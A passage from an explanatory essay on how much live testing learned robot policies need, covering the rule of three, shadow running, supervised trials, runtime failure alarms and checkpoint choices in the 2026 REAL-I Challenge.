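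A short live test may be enough to reject a bad policy, but showing that a policy is very safe takes many more trials. If a policy's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). Twenty perfect trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. Showing that a policy injures someone in fewer than one run in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an injury.

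### Making the first trials safer

The least risky step is *shadow running*, in which the policy receives live camera images and its commands are logged while a person or an existing controller operates the machine. This tests the policy with the current lighting, cameras and computer delays. On Cowling's arm, it might have identified the policies that stayed at rest in a dim room. But the operator's actions determine which images the policy receives, so shadow running does not test recovery from the policy's own mistakes.

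The next step is to let the policy act under supervision, at low speed, with soft objects and limits on where the arm can go. If a supervisor prevents four out of five incidents, the 580 trials in the opening example cause about six incidents instead of 29, and the test will have prevented as many incidents as it caused after about 600 runs rather than 2,900. The evaluator must decide in advance how to count an intervention, because nobody knows whether the policy would have recovered. With a fast car, the supervisor may react too late.

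Software can also detect signs of failure while a policy runs. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, raises an alarm only when two warning signs both persist. The first is a run of unfamiliar observations, detected by random network distillation. The second is disagreement among many action sequences that the policy generates for the same observation. The method measures this disagreement by entropy rather than variance, because a policy that could pass an obstacle on either side has widely different options but may still have low uncertainty.

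Römer and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using a few successful rollouts, so the system needs no recorded failures. But collecting those rollouts means running the policy, so the alarm can't protect the first trials. Its guarantee limits false alarms during successful runs, but not missed failures. An arm that never leaves its rest pose would probably escape detection, since the scene is familiar and the policy consistently keeps the arm still. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore adds a vision-language model that checks for stalled progress. Either kind of alarm helps only if the machine can stop safely.

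### A few trials a day

Teams in the REAL-I Challenge, held at the ICRA robotics conference in 2026, had to choose policies with very little live testing. They trained a two-armed humanoid robot to turn over metal parts, move bottles and scan parcels, using only the organisers' demonstrations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Better Train VLAs*, report that each team had only a few real-robot evaluations a day, too few to compare checkpoints thoroughly.

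The winning team, NUS-CLEAR, chose checkpoints by held-out action error. It had only about 100 demonstrations from the site of the final, and it kept the shortest 5% and longest 5% out of training. These often contained hesitation or incomplete attempts, but they also included situations missing from the rest. Rising error on these demonstrations would be a sign that the policy was memorising its small training set and losing skills from earlier training. The runner-up, RCL-Lab, could not run its own robot tests and submitted the last checkpoint from each training run.

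The two teams finished with 71.0 and 69.1 points out of 100. They used different models and treated their data differently, so the small gap is hardly evidence that held-out error was the better rule. The gap does suggest that a strong model with a sensible training schedule can do well without careful checkpoint selection.

The simulation stage was a poor guide to the final. Among the top six teams, simulation scores have a rank correlation of −0.77 with scores in the final, compared with +0.43 for scores from an earlier real-robot stage. The simulated tasks were different, and the top six excludes teams that did badly at every stage, which lowers both correlations. Still, a team could have badly misjudged its readiness by relying on its simulation score.

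### Whether to test live at all

The case for never testing live is strongest when a mistake is irreversible and harms people who did not agree to the risk. A few trials would only slightly reduce uncertainty about rare disasters, as the rule of three shows. There is also usually an alternative to accepting an unknown policy when recorded data cannot settle the choice. A hospital can continue its doctors' usual practice, and a car can keep its human driver.

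The objection is that deployment is a live test. If a policy has never run in the real setting, its first day of use is its first trial, probably with less supervision, no rule for stopping and more people at risk. Refusing live tests therefore avoids harm only if the policy is not deployed either. But if the policy would have been better than current practice, not deploying it forgoes that improvement, and the loss also grows with time.

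For a small robot arm, these arguments favour a few supervised trials of a shortlist, since major failures show up quickly and incidents do little damage. For a car, they favour shadow running and simulation first, then supervised driving in restricted conditions. For drug doses, they support at most a controlled trial of one or two policies that doctors already consider acceptable.
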